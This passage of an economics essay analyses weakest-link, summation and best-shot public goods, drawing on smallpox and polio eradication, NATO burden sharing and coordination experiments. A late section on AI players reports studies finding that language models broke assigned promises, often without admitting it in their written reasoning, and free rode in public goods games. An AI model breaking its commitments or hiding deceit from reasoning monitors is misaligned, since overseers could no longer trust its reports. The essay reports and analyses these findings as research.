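That agreement may be small. For the ten defenders above, the payoffs before any payments are as follows.

| Agreement | Effort of each defender | Chance of success | Weak defender gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 33% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Weak defender and one partner | 1.01 | 64% | −0.06 | 1.53 |
| All ten | 1.32 | 73% | −0.22 | 1.61 |

The full agreement is unstable. If one of the nine strong members leaves, the rest keep protection at almost the same level, so the member that left loses very little and no longer has to help pay the weak defender. The same is true of any agreement with two or more strong members. Only the pair of one strong member and the weak defender is stable, because protection would drop back to 33 percent if the strong member left. That member has to pay at least 0.15 to keep the weak defender in, while the other eight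 strong defenders get the same protection without paying.

A group of nine equal defenders and one much weaker one is close to the worst mix for a stable agreement. Caparrós and Finus find that agreements hold best when the weaker members are near each other and just below the average, and a single member with much more at stake pays them all. But cooperation often achieves less in these more stable groups, because the weakest member was already doing a fair amount.

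As Caparrós and Finus point out, these results depend on the pessimistic assumption that the remaining members keep cooperating after one leaves, which is the mildest possible punishment. If the agreement collapsed whenever anyone withdrew, each strong member would lose 0.68 by leaving and save only 0.04, so all ten would stay. A treaty that lapses unless everyone takes part might achieve more, if its members really would let it lapse.

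### Smallpox eradication

Disease eradication is the standard weakest-link task among real ones. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), works out why from R₀, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. With a fully effective vaccine, the disease dies out in a country once the vaccinated share of the population reaches

p = 1 − 1/R₀

Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so 83 percent of people must be immune to stop it from spreading. If people mostly mix within their own countries, polio is eradicated only when the country with the lowest vaccination coverage reaches this share. Until then, every other country can be reinfected, as Botswana was when smallpox returned from South Africa.

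Until a disease is eradicated, a country can protect itself, much as Brooks's worried islander can. Rich countries continued to vaccinate and so protected themselves from smallpox long before it was gone elsewhere. But vaccination was expensive, and the vaccine killed a few people in every million who received it. For these countries, the part of eradication's benefit that depended on the weakest link was being able to stop vaccinating.

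In *Eradication versus control* (2004), Barrett estimates the world's gain at about $1.35 billion a year, for international funding of about $100 million in total, a ratio of roughly 450 to 1. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year. He estimates that it would have got back 50 times its money if it had provided all the international funding itself.

Many poor countries also had good reason to act. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, at an extra cost of only $17 million. It had tried to eliminate smallpox on its own and failed, as had others. Barrett blames a lack of technical and managerial expertise rather than of incentive. Ethiopia was closer to the weak defender in the model. *Towards the endgame and beyond* reports that famine was a much bigger problem there than smallpox, which circulated in a mild form.

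The smallpox campaign used several of the remedies above. The Center for Global Development reports that international donors gave $98 million and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million, so donors paid about a third of the total. The campaign also set minimum standards. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* lists poor-quality supplies among the campaign's early difficulties, and clear quality standards, with reference laboratories to test against them, among the reasons it succeeded.

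Raising the donors' third was surprisingly hard. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved the first budget, just $50,000 for each country that needed a program, by two votes. For the first seven years, cash donations totaled less than $200,000 a year. The United States gave the most, but the campaign met its funding needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, contributed. Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would pay and partly because it thought countries that shared the benefit should share the cost. The gains were also spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), he concludes that eradication very nearly failed.

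The free riding was among the donors, not the countries with smallpox. This fits the model, in which a weak defender's neighbors would each rather someone else helped it. It fits less well with Barrett's confidence that a country with enough at stake will pay for everything, because the stakes were high and the bill was small, yet the money still came late.

The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Health workers isolated the patient and vaccinated the people he had met, and Barrett believes the disease would still exist if they had not. Somalia then had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and in his Resources commentary Barrett doubted that the world could eradicate smallpox if it had to do so again. According to DCP3, a reference work on disease control, the campaign's leaders considered smallpox unique and foresaw no other candidate for eradication.

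#### Polio in 2026

The effort to eradicate polio has justified much of that pessimism. According to *Polio health economics*, WHO's member states resolved in 1988 to eradicate the disease by 2000. In 2004, Barrett reported that eradication was expected around 2005. A few years later, in the Resources commentary, he named the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan as one of the places delaying it. Those two countries are now the only ones where wild poliovirus is endemic.

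Pakistan's polio cases fell from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). By early December 2026, Pakistan had recorded 12 for the year. But Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Afghan officials blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, where the virus still circulates. The two countries had 52 cases between them in 2025 and have had at least 54 in 2026, so Pakistan's improvement has not brought the world any closer to being able to stop vaccinating.

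Barrett's theory suggests one reason why the last stretch of eradication is so hard. Each country that eliminates a disease makes imported infections rarer for the rest, which weakens their reasons to eliminate it too. The last country to act ends the disease for everyone but counts only its own benefit, so in some cases it will not act even if every other country already has. Mutual trust is not enough in those cases, and somebody has to enforce an agreement. WHO has no power to punish a state, so its polio team has instead publicly named countries that fall behind.

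Levin (2026), in *World Polio Day*, reports for the British Polio Fellowship, a charity, that the United Kingdom has decided to end its direct funding for the Global Polio Eradication Initiative. The doctors Levin cites warn that the risk of an outbreak has increased, with vaccination rates falling and the virus turning up more often in sewers. They are campaigning for the money, but their warning is consistent with the theory, since a country that stops helping the weakest link has to rely more on its own defenses.

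The weakest places may lack something other than money. Four of Pakistan's 12 polio cases in 2026 were in Bannu, a district in the northwest. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) attributes missed vaccinations there to security problems that limit access. The government plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children across 167 districts in mid-December. But paying the government more, or holding it to a stricter standard, would not by itself make Bannu safe for vaccinators.

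## Tasks in which everyone's effort adds up

In a summation task, everyone's safety depends on the defenders' total effort. Vaccination coverage within a country works roughly this way, as does much of the work of fixing software flaws. In the model, the ten defenders stop adding effort when their total reaches ln 4, or about 1.39 units, which is the amount a lone defender would choose. The defense then succeeds 75 percent of the time.

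The total would be the same with two defenders or a hundred, because the others cut back by as much as each newcomer adds. But the optimal total rises as defenders join, since each unit of effort then protects more of them.

| Number of defenders | Total effort in equilibrium | Chance of success | Total effort at the optimum | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 75% | 1.39 | 75% |
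| 2 | 1.39 | 75% | 2.08 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.39 | 75% | 3.69 | 97.5% |
| 100 | 1.39 | 75% | 5.99 | 99.75% |

With ten defenders, free riding lowers the chance of success from 97.5 to 75 percent. If they split the work equally, each defender's payoff is 2.86 in equilibrium, compared with 3.53 at the optimum. The chance of failure in equilibrium is ten times as high as at the optimum with ten defenders, and a hundred times as high with a hundred.

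Gifts from outside have the same problem. If a donor gives 1 unit, the ten defenders cut their own total from 1.39 units to 0.39 and are no safer than before. Protection improves only if the donor gives more than 1.39 units.

### Who does the work

When the defenders are identical, the model determines their total effort but not how they divide it. Each could contribute 0.139 units, or one could contribute the whole total. Varian shows that when the defenders differ, the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio supplies all the effort.

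That defender's effort may be expensive. Suppose one defender values success at 4 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while another values it at 10 but pays 2. The second has the higher ratio of value to cost, so in equilibrium it supplies 1.61 units at a cost of 3.22, and the defense succeeds 80 percent of the time. At the optimum, the first would supply 2.64 units, which would cost less, at 2.64, and raise the chance of success to 93 percent.

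Acting in turn helps in a weakest-link task, but Varian finds that it leaves protection the same or lower under summation. When two defenders choose at the same time, the one with more at stake cannot leave the job to the other, because it would want to top up the other's smaller effort. If it moves first and cannot change its mind, it can supply nothing, leave the job to the other and accept less protection, as it can in a best-shot task. A government could commit itself to this by disbanding units that would take years to rebuild.

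In practice, one defender rarely does everything, partly because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose that x units cost a defender x²/2, and that two defenders value success at 8 and 4. With a constant cost per unit, the first would do all the work. With rising costs, the first supplies 1.24 units and the second 0.62. The first still bears four-fifths of the total cost and receives two-thirds of the benefit.

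Income effects also spread the work. As a country spends more on defense, it has less left for everything else, and each further cut there hurts more. Free protection from an ally works like extra income, and the country will usually spend some of that on defense. But this may not spread the work very far. Suppose two countries would each spend a tenth of their income on defense if they were alone, whatever that income was. If their incomes are 110 and 100, then under the simplest preferences that fit this description, the larger spends about 10.5 in an alliance and the smaller about 0.5. If the larger has twice the income, the smaller spends nothing.

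### Large and small allies

The economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) used this reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* to explain a long-running American complaint that the United States paid too much for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and its smaller allies paid too little.

Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and the same income per person. Big Atlantis has twice as many people. Suppose it also provides twice as much defense, so that the burden is proportional to size. One more unit of defense would protect everyone in both countries, so it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, but it would cost the same whichever country provided it. Either Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back, and the burden stops being proportional. Economists call this the exploitation of the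 large by the small, though Olson and Zeckhauser did not think the small allies were behaving badly. They thought each country was following its own interest, so they expected lectures about fairness to achieve nothing.

Bargaining doesn't help the large ally either. A large ally cannot credibly threaten to abandon a small one, because an enemy that conquers the small ally becomes stronger.

To test the theory, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of national product they spent on defense. The United States, which spent 9.0 percent, came first on both lists, and Luxembourg, which spent 1.7 percent, came last on both. The rank correlation was 0.49 (1 would mean identical rankings), which is statistically significant but not overwhelming. The United States accounted for 60 percent of the group's combined national product and 71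 percent of its defense spending.

Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defense share, 7.7 percent, and without it the correlation would have been 0.73. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola for its own purposes, and it could not leave the cost of that war to its allies as it could with the common defense. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion from such cases that an alliance may be better armed if its members have private quarrels.

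### Deterrence and territorial defense

The pattern did not last. In *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, Sandler and Murdoch (2000) report that studies of the years up to 1966 all found a significant correlation between an ally's size and its burden, but that from 1967 the correlation was mostly insignificant. Sandler and Murdoch found no sign of disproportionate sharing in the 1990s.

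They attribute this to a change in what NATO was producing. Until 1967 it relied on the threat of an American nuclear strike in response to any Soviet attack. Such a threat comes close to a pure public good. As long as the enemy believes it, adding an ally takes nothing away from the others, because the same missiles can deter an attack on 15 allies or on 18. Excluding an ally from this protection is also hard. An attack on West Germany would have killed American soldiers stationed there, which made it difficult for the United States to stay out.

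In 1967 NATO adopted a doctrine called flexible response, under which it would meet an attack with proportionate force and escalate only if necessary. That required armies, and soldiers guarding one stretch of frontier can't guard another. If 100,000 soldiers guard a 1,000-kilometer frontier, there are 100 per kilometer, but that falls to about 67 if a new ally adds 500 kilometers of frontier and no soldiers. Commanders can also choose which ally's frontier to hold, so an ally without its own army risks going undefended. A country can also use conventional forces for its own purposes, as Britain did in the Falkland Islands. A small country therefore gets more from its own tanks than from its own share of a nuclear deterrent.

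Geography can also reduce how much allies have to defend. Sandler and Murdoch describe three square countries in a row. If each guards its whole perimeter, they have 12 sides to defend, but as allies they have only 8. A new member may therefore lower or raise the others' costs, depending on where it lies. Under pure deterrence, its location would hardly matter.

This account makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Each test compares about 15 countries, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably. The researchers also matched the results to changes in doctrine that they already knew about.

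Sandler and Murdoch also predicted that the imbalance would return, because peacekeeping and crisis management benefit every ally, and only the largest were investing in the means to move forces abroad. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no imbalance up to 2009 and the first evidence of it in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence of it for 2011 to 2017.

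The pattern looks weaker outside NATO. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members free ride when they account for a small share of the alliance's combined economy.

However, allies can free ride on each other even if the small ones don't do it most. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, tested for free riding more directly. They added foreign aid and United Nations peacekeeping to military spending, and found that NATO members spent less on security when their allies spent more. The summation model predicts this response, which is probably better evidence for free riding than any ranking by size.

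### NATO's new spending target

NATO's members have tried to fix the problem with a common target. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, they pledged to spend 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defense. At a summit in The Hague in 2025, they raised the target to 5 percent by 2035, with 3.5 percent of GDP for core defense, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 percent for related needs, such as protecting infrastructure. According to NATO, the European members and Canada raised their combined defense spending from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 percent in 2025, and the amount they spent rose by nearly 20 percent in 2025.

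The imbalance has shrunk but not disappeared. *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian research center ICDS, forecasts that the United States will spend $850 billion in 2026 and the other members $634 billion. The others' share of the total would be 42.7 percent, up from 30.3 percent in 2021.

The ranking of individual countries no longer looks much like it did in 1964. *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) reports these estimates of core defense spending for 2026.

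| Country | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33% |
| Estonia | 5.1% |
| Latvia | 4.92% |
| Poland | 4.68% |
| Greece | 3.65% |
| United States | 3.17% |
| Germany | 2.69% |
| United Kingdom | 2.56% |
| France | 2.22% |
| Belgium | 2% |

The three Baltic states at the top have some of the alliance's smaller economies. In 2000, Sandler and Murdoch calculated that admitting them would make burden sharing more lopsided. That calculation assumed the three states would keep spending the same share of GDP, but they have since raised it.

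The Baltic countries have more to fear because they border Russia, but in the pure summation model that would not be enough to explain their contributions. Contributions in that model depend on the absolute value a country places on protection, so a country as small as Estonia would contribute nothing unless it valued protection more than the United States does. The Baltic figures make sense only if these countries get something from their own forces that American forces do not give them, perhaps troops who are certain to be on their border or insurance against the Americans not coming.

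It is hard to tell how much the old 2 percent target has itself raised spending. It cannot explain spending in the Baltic states, which are far above it. But ICDS counts ten members only slightly above 2 percent in 2026. So many countries would be unlikely to land there by chance, which suggests that the pledge, or American pressure to honor it, raised spending by some of the governments with the least reason of their own to spend.

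### Raising the total

Within a country, a government can tax the defenders and buy the optimal 3.69 units of effort itself. A small tax would fail for the same reason as the donor's gift. If it paid for 1 unit of effort, the defenders would cut 1 unit of their own.

An alliance can't tax its members, but some of them could merge. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that even a union of NATO's smaller members would help. If five of the ten defenders formed a union that valued success at 20, it would supply ln 20, or about 3.00 units, and the defense would succeed 95 percent of the time. Each member of the union would get 3.20 and each outsider 3.80. Both are better than the 2.86 each defender gets without a union, although everyone would rather be an outsider.

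A donor can do much better with a matching grant than with a gift. Suppose it adds one unit for every unit the defenders supply. Each unit a defender supplies then yields two units of protection, so the defenders keep contributing until the total reaches ln 8, or 2.08 units, and the defense succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. The donor has supplied 1.04 of those units. If it had given the same 1.04 units unconditionally, the total would have stayed at 1.39. To reach the optimum with ten defenders, the donor would have to add nine units for every one they supply.

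Cost shares, which brought a single provider to the optimum under best shot, also work here. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling to fix each ally's percentage of the bill and leave the total open. An ally with a 10 percent share then gets ten dollars' worth of defense for each dollar it pays. If one defender values success at 13 and each of the other nine values it at 3, they will disagree about the total under equal shares, because the first wants 4.87 units and the others want 3.40. With shares of 32.5 and 7.5 percent, in proportion to what each has at stake, they all want 3.69 units, which is the optimum. But each government has a reason to understate its stake before the shares are fixed.

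NATO already paid for its shared pipelines and supply depots in this way. In 1960 the United States accounted for 74 percent of the members' military budgets but only 37 percent of these infrastructure costs, and the smaller allies tended to contribute a larger fraction of their income than the large ones. This is some of the best evidence in the 1966 paper, because the same countries faced the same enemy under two different payment rules. But the comparison is imperfect because, as Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge, the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave many of the smaller allies a private reason to pay.

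None of these cost-sharing schemes ensures that the defender with the lowest cost does the work, but liability can. Varian shows that under summation, all the liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which lawyers call the least-cost avoider. In the earlier example, the defender with a cost of 1 values success at 4 and the one with a cost of 2 values it at 10. If the first has to pay 10 to the second whenever the defense fails, the first has 14 at stake and supplies the optimal 2.64 units, while the second is fully insured and supplies nothing.

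Varian warns that if the compensation is too generous, the other party may prefer the defense to fail, and that a real failure would bring many plaintiffs who all exaggerate their losses. A bigger problem arises when each extra unit costs more than the last. Suppose again that x units cost x²/2, and make one of the ten identical defenders compensate the other nine for any failure. That defender then supplies 2.70 units alone. Without any liability, the ten would together have supplied the same amount at a tenth of the cost.

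## What people do when they play these games

In theory, people free ride most under best shot and least under weakest link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They wanted to explain why people free ride much less than economists expect, and suspected that part of the reason was the aggregation rule, since many real public goods do not depend simply on the total of everyone's contributions.

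When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. When they instead submitted sealed bids at the same time under the same rules, they only partly achieved the theoretical ideal.

Moving in turn removes most of the guesswork. With sealed bids, each player has to predict what all the others will bid, and in a large weakest-link group those predictions can be badly wrong.

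### The minimum-effort game

The best-known demonstration came a year later from the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes their experiment. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played ten rounds without talking to each other. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player earned 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort, plus a fixed 60 cents. After each round, the players learned only the group's lowest effort. The table gives some of the payoffs.

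| Player's own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any common effort is an equilibrium, and the best one, in which everybody chooses 7, pays nearly twice as much as the worst. Crawford considers 7 the obviously correct choice for a group that wants to coordinate. The students' efforts varied widely at first and then fell. Within ten rounds, 72 percent had reached an effort of 1, which was the most common choice in the last round of every session.

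The experimenters then made effort free. In the first round 84 percent of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. So they understood the game and knew how to earn the most money. But when the experimenters brought back the 10-cent cost, 84 percent of the students were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had just seen their group do much better.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of this research, report that two players who met repeatedly managed to coordinate on the best outcome, while players who drew a new partner each round did not. Fixed pairs may succeed partly because they can recover from low choices more easily than large groups can. Suppose everybody has chosen 1, and each player has an even chance of trying 7 in the next round. In a pair, both players try it a quarter of the time, and partners who stay together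 can build on that success. In a group of 16, all of them try it at once about one time in 65,000.

### Why theory and experiment disagree

In theory, the weakest link is a mild problem because nobody gains by free riding, and the experiment does not contradict this. A student who chose 1 while everyone else chose 7 would earn 70 cents instead of $1.30. But choosing 1 is safer, because it pays 70 cents whatever the others do, while choosing 7 may pay only 10 cents.

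If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better only when there is at least an even chance that all of them will choose 7. The trust this takes grows with the size of the group, as in the earlier example with ten defenders. A player needs to be 50 percent sure of a single partner, but about 95 percent sure of each of 15 others. A few nervous players are enough to make caution reasonable for everyone else, and once the minimum has dropped, even confident players lose money by choosing a higher number.

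The equilibrium analysis shows that a group can maintain a high level of effort once it has reached it, but not how the group gets there.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran a version in which payoffs depended on the middle effort in a group of nine, where one careless player has little influence. Those groups did not collapse. They mostly stayed near the middle effort they started with, which was neither the best outcome nor the safest. This stability may not be due only to the switch from the lowest effort to the middle one, because Devetag and Ortmann point out that the penalties differed too. In the middle-effort game, they rose steeply with distance from the middle and could make a player's payoff negative.

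### What restores coordination

Several other teams repeated the minimum-effort game in groups of 6 to 14 and saw the same collapse. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, concludes from earlier experiments that large groups never coordinate efficiently. Devetag and Ortmann conclude nearly the opposite, that coordination failure is probably the exception both inside and outside the laboratory. They disagree less than it sounds, because the original design, with costly effort, no communication and little feedback, makes coordination very hard for a large group, and quite modest changes to it can help.

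Bonuses are one such change. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which Jordi Brandts and David Cooper raised the payoff for the best outcome, left the payoff for the worst one unchanged, and found that more groups succeeded. This may be because a larger reward makes a high choice worthwhile even when a player is less sure of the others. If each unit of minimum effort in the Texas game had paid 60 cents instead of 20, a player would have needed only a one-in-six chance that all the others would choose 7. In a group of 16, tripling the reward this way would have lowered the confidence needed in each of the others only from 95 percent to 89 percent.

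Smaller steps between effort levels may also help. When players could choose among 101 levels of effort instead of 7, and had twice as many rounds, their effort tended to drift upward. With smaller steps, a player can test a slightly higher effort for very little money. But the experimenters changed the step size and the number of rounds together, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

Communication has worked very well in small games. In one two-player version, a safe choice paid 800 points, and a risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Coordination failure was widespread without communication. A significant amount remained when only one player could send messages, but it disappeared when both could.

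Weber's own remedy is to let a pair or a small group learn to coordinate, then add members who know the group's history, one or a few at a time. Groups grown this way can stay efficient at sizes where a new group would fail. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players managed the growth themselves by leaving groups or merging them, and larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups came to dominate most of these communities. They grew from small founding groups whose members made the maximum effort and did not panic when effort occasionally dipped. Players who had doubted at first eventually followed the norm.

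These two results apply only partly to defending the whole world. In the laboratory, people who have not yet joined cannot hurt the group, but in smallpox eradication the virus could spread back into the founding group from a country outside it. Growing a coalition slowly can build trust and a record of good work among its members, but the weakest link remains outside until the last country joins.

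### When nobody knows how much is enough

Defenders often do not know how much protection is enough. A more recent experiment at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics tested how this uncertainty affects behavior under summation and weakest link. Students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €0.50 each. Every token contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

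Under weakest link, every player had to reach the threshold individually, while under summation only the group's total had to reach it. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens each, or 150 in total. Others knew only that the computer would draw it at random between 10 and 20 tokens each, or 100 and 200 in total.

In theory, this uncertainty should make summation groups fail. Above ten tokens, one more token costs a player 50 cents and returns only 5 cents, plus about one percentage point in the chance of success, which is worth 15 cents. The only equilibrium in which all players contribute the same amount is therefore one in which nobody contributes. In a weakest-link group where everyone contributes the same number of tokens, from 10 to 20, a player who contributes one fewer lowers everyone's chance of success by nine percentage points. That player loses about €1.36 to save at most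 50 cents, so every common level in this range is an equilibrium.

The students did the reverse. They played once without communicating and once in new groups, after each student had announced a non-binding pledge and proposed a group total. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known | 30% | 90% |
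| Weakest link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

When the threshold was known and players could make pledges, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups. Of the 100 students in the weakest-link groups, 99 contributed at least 15 tokens, and only one group failed. Uncertainty about the threshold sharply reduced the weakest-link groups' success but made no statistically significant difference to the summation groups. Even a narrow range, from 14 to 16 tokens per person, cut the weakest-link groups' chance of success to 46 percent, compared with 74 percent for the matching summation groups.

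The average contribution hardly changed with uncertainty under either rule, but under weakest link a few people gave very little when there was uncertainty. About 5 percent of the students contributed nothing, and a random group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one such person. Of the actual groups, 40 percent had a member who gave so far below the range that failure was certain. Under summation, larger contributions from others made up for similarly small ones.

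A weakest-link defense is therefore much more likely to work when somebody can name a sufficient level of effort, as epidemiologists can for polio vaccination. Everyone can then expect the others to aim for that level.

#### What pledges are worth

When the threshold was known, pledges tripled the success rate of weakest-link groups and doubled that of summation groups. In these groups, 77 percent of weakest-link players contributed exactly what they had pledged, compared with 52 percent of summation players. The gap makes sense because a summation player can keep tokens and hope that someone else has given extra.

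The round with pledges always came second, so experience could account for some of the improvement, although the students got no feedback between rounds. Each combination of rule and threshold also had only about ten groups. The result for summation is even less certain, because Barrett and Dannenberg got a very different one in similar experiments. In theirs, success under summation fell from 80 percent with a known threshold to 7 percent with an uncertain one, and players who faced uncertainty contributed only about half of what they had pledged. Their players had first had five practice rounds, which may have taught them how little they could rely on pledges. If so, pledges can lose much of their benefit when players have seen earlier ones broken.

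### From students to governments

The stakes in all these games were small. A student in the Texas experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a session of about two hours, and the students in Vienna stood to lose €15. Real defenders have far more at stake, but in a weakest-link task the size of the stakes matters less than the ratio of benefit to cost, which was only 2 to 1 in the Texas game.

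Suppose that 192 governments must all contribute for a weakest-link task to succeed, and that success is worth 100 times what each contributes. A government should then contribute if it sees at least a 1 percent chance that all the others will. To reach even that 1 percent, it must be about 97.6 percent sure of each of the other 191. If success were worth only twice the contribution, it would have to be about 99.6 percent sure of each. High stakes can therefore encourage contributions in a group of two or three, but they help much less in a group of two hundred.

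Most of the players were students, who made their decisions within minutes and often couldn't talk to each other. Governments negotiate for years, inspect each other's work and can link one issue to another, so these experiments may understate their prospects. The experiments may also overstate them, because the players in a group usually had identical costs and benefits, whereas countries differ widely in what they can afford and how much they care.

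There was also no attacker. The Vienna threshold was drawn at random, regardless of who had contributed least, so a group with one weak member could still succeed if the draw was low. An enemy who could see that member would target them.

### When the players are AI systems

Researchers have begun to test large language models on the same games, since such models may eventually run parts of these defenses. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. In their weakest-link game, ten players chose efforts from 0 to 10 over five rounds, with the same 2-to-1 ratio of benefit to cost as in Texas. The models came close to the best outcome 64 percent of the time, whereas people in such games typically end up at an average effort of about 3 or 4. In a public goods game with summed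 contributions, the models came close to the best outcome only 2.4 percent of the time.

This ranking, with the weakest link easy and summation hard, matches theory but not what large groups of people usually do. One possible reason is that each model was playing with copies of itself, which makes the others' choices easier to predict. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested this kind of coordination in games that copies of one model play once without communicating. In two-player games, the copies usually did better than the equilibrium benchmark, especially when they had to match each other's actions to succeed. In team games they were far less reliable, and when each player had three possible actions, most models scored below the benchmark. The defenders in a plural shield may therefore find it easier to agree if they all run one model, but they would also share that model's faults. Defenders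 with different owners may well run different models, and we can infer little from these results about how well those would coordinate.

AI players behave more like people when contributions are added together. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) followed three models through ten rounds of a public goods game. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 percent and then declined, much as it does among human players. It fell faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than when they were in English. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length become free riders in such games. Kumar and colleagues did not find this in their larger set, where reasoning versions were on average no further from the best outcome than the others.

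It is also uncertain how well the games predict real work. Kumar and colleagues had the same models analyze scientific data in teams. Models that had put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality.

Pledges between AI defenders may be less reliable than those between the Vienna students. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then let each model choose its action privately. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of cases.

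That figure means different things under different rules. In three-player weakest-link games, GPT-5 broke its promise 83 percent of the time, each time raising its own payoff without lowering the group's minimum, for example by dropping effort that another player's lower promise had already made useless. It also broke 83 percent of its promises in the public goods game, where every breach took money from the group. Since a sixth of the assigned promises were to contribute nothing, GPT-5 must have broken nearly every promise to contribute something. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, kept all of its promises in the same game.

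The test was harsh because the instructions told the models to maximize their own payout, there was no later round in which they could be punished for breaking a promise, and the promises were not their own. An AI defender with different instructions might behave much better. More worryingly, most models usually broke their promises without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, so an overseer who searched that reasoning for admissions of deceit would miss most of the breaches.

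Keeping a promise was not always the better choice either. In the volunteer's dilemma, everybody lost $5 if nobody volunteered. In three-player games, the model Qwen3-235B kept every promise it was assigned, even when it had promised to stay idle and neither of the other players had offered to act.

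## Tasks that mix the structures, with pandemics as the example

Weakest link, summation and best shot are three points on one scale, and many real tasks lie between them. A single formula, the power mean, covers the whole scale:

F = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

When the exponent r is 1, F is the average, which is the sum divided by n, and every unit counts equally. Lowering r gives small contributions more influence and raising it gives large ones more, so F approaches the minimum as r becomes very negative and the maximum as r becomes very large. The table shows F for contributions of 2, 5 and 9, and how much F would rise if one of the three defenders added a unit.

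| r | F | Gain if the 2 becomes 3 | Gain if the 5 becomes 6 | Gain if the 9 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative (weakest link) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (weaker-link) | 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1 (average) | 5.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 (better-shot) | 6.1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Very large (best shot) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Weaker-link goods have an r below 1, and better-shot goods have an r above 1. Among weaker-link goods, the sign of r matters a lot. If the defender contributing 2 stops contributing, F falls to zero for any negative r, as it does under weakest link, but only from 4.9 to 3.0 at r = 0.5.

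The formula treats all defenders alike, which is often unrealistic. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), an economic analysis of the pandemic response, gives the example of an outbreak in which efforts close to the source matter more. The formula can account for this if each contribution has its own weight.

### Equilibria along the scale

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use the same formula without dividing by n. They prove that a weaker-link task has exactly one equilibrium if each defender would spend part of any extra income on protection and part on other things. If r is negative, the proof requires one more technical condition. A pure weakest-link task has a range of equilibria, so which one will occur is uncertain only at that end of the scale.

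The single equilibrium does not approach the best weakest-link outcome as r becomes very negative. Suppose each defender has an income of 100, and its satisfaction is its private spending multiplied by the level of protection. In the best equilibrium under pure weakest link, each defender spends 50 on protection. Just short of pure weakest link, the only equilibrium is about 33 each with two defenders and 9 each with ten, and it falls towards zero as the group grows. This happens because, when all contributions are equal, a small addition by one of n defenders raises F by only 1/n of that amount, however negative r is, while that defender bears the full cost. This, like mistrust, is a reason to doubt Hirshleifer's view that defenders will naturally settle on the best weakest-link equilibrium.

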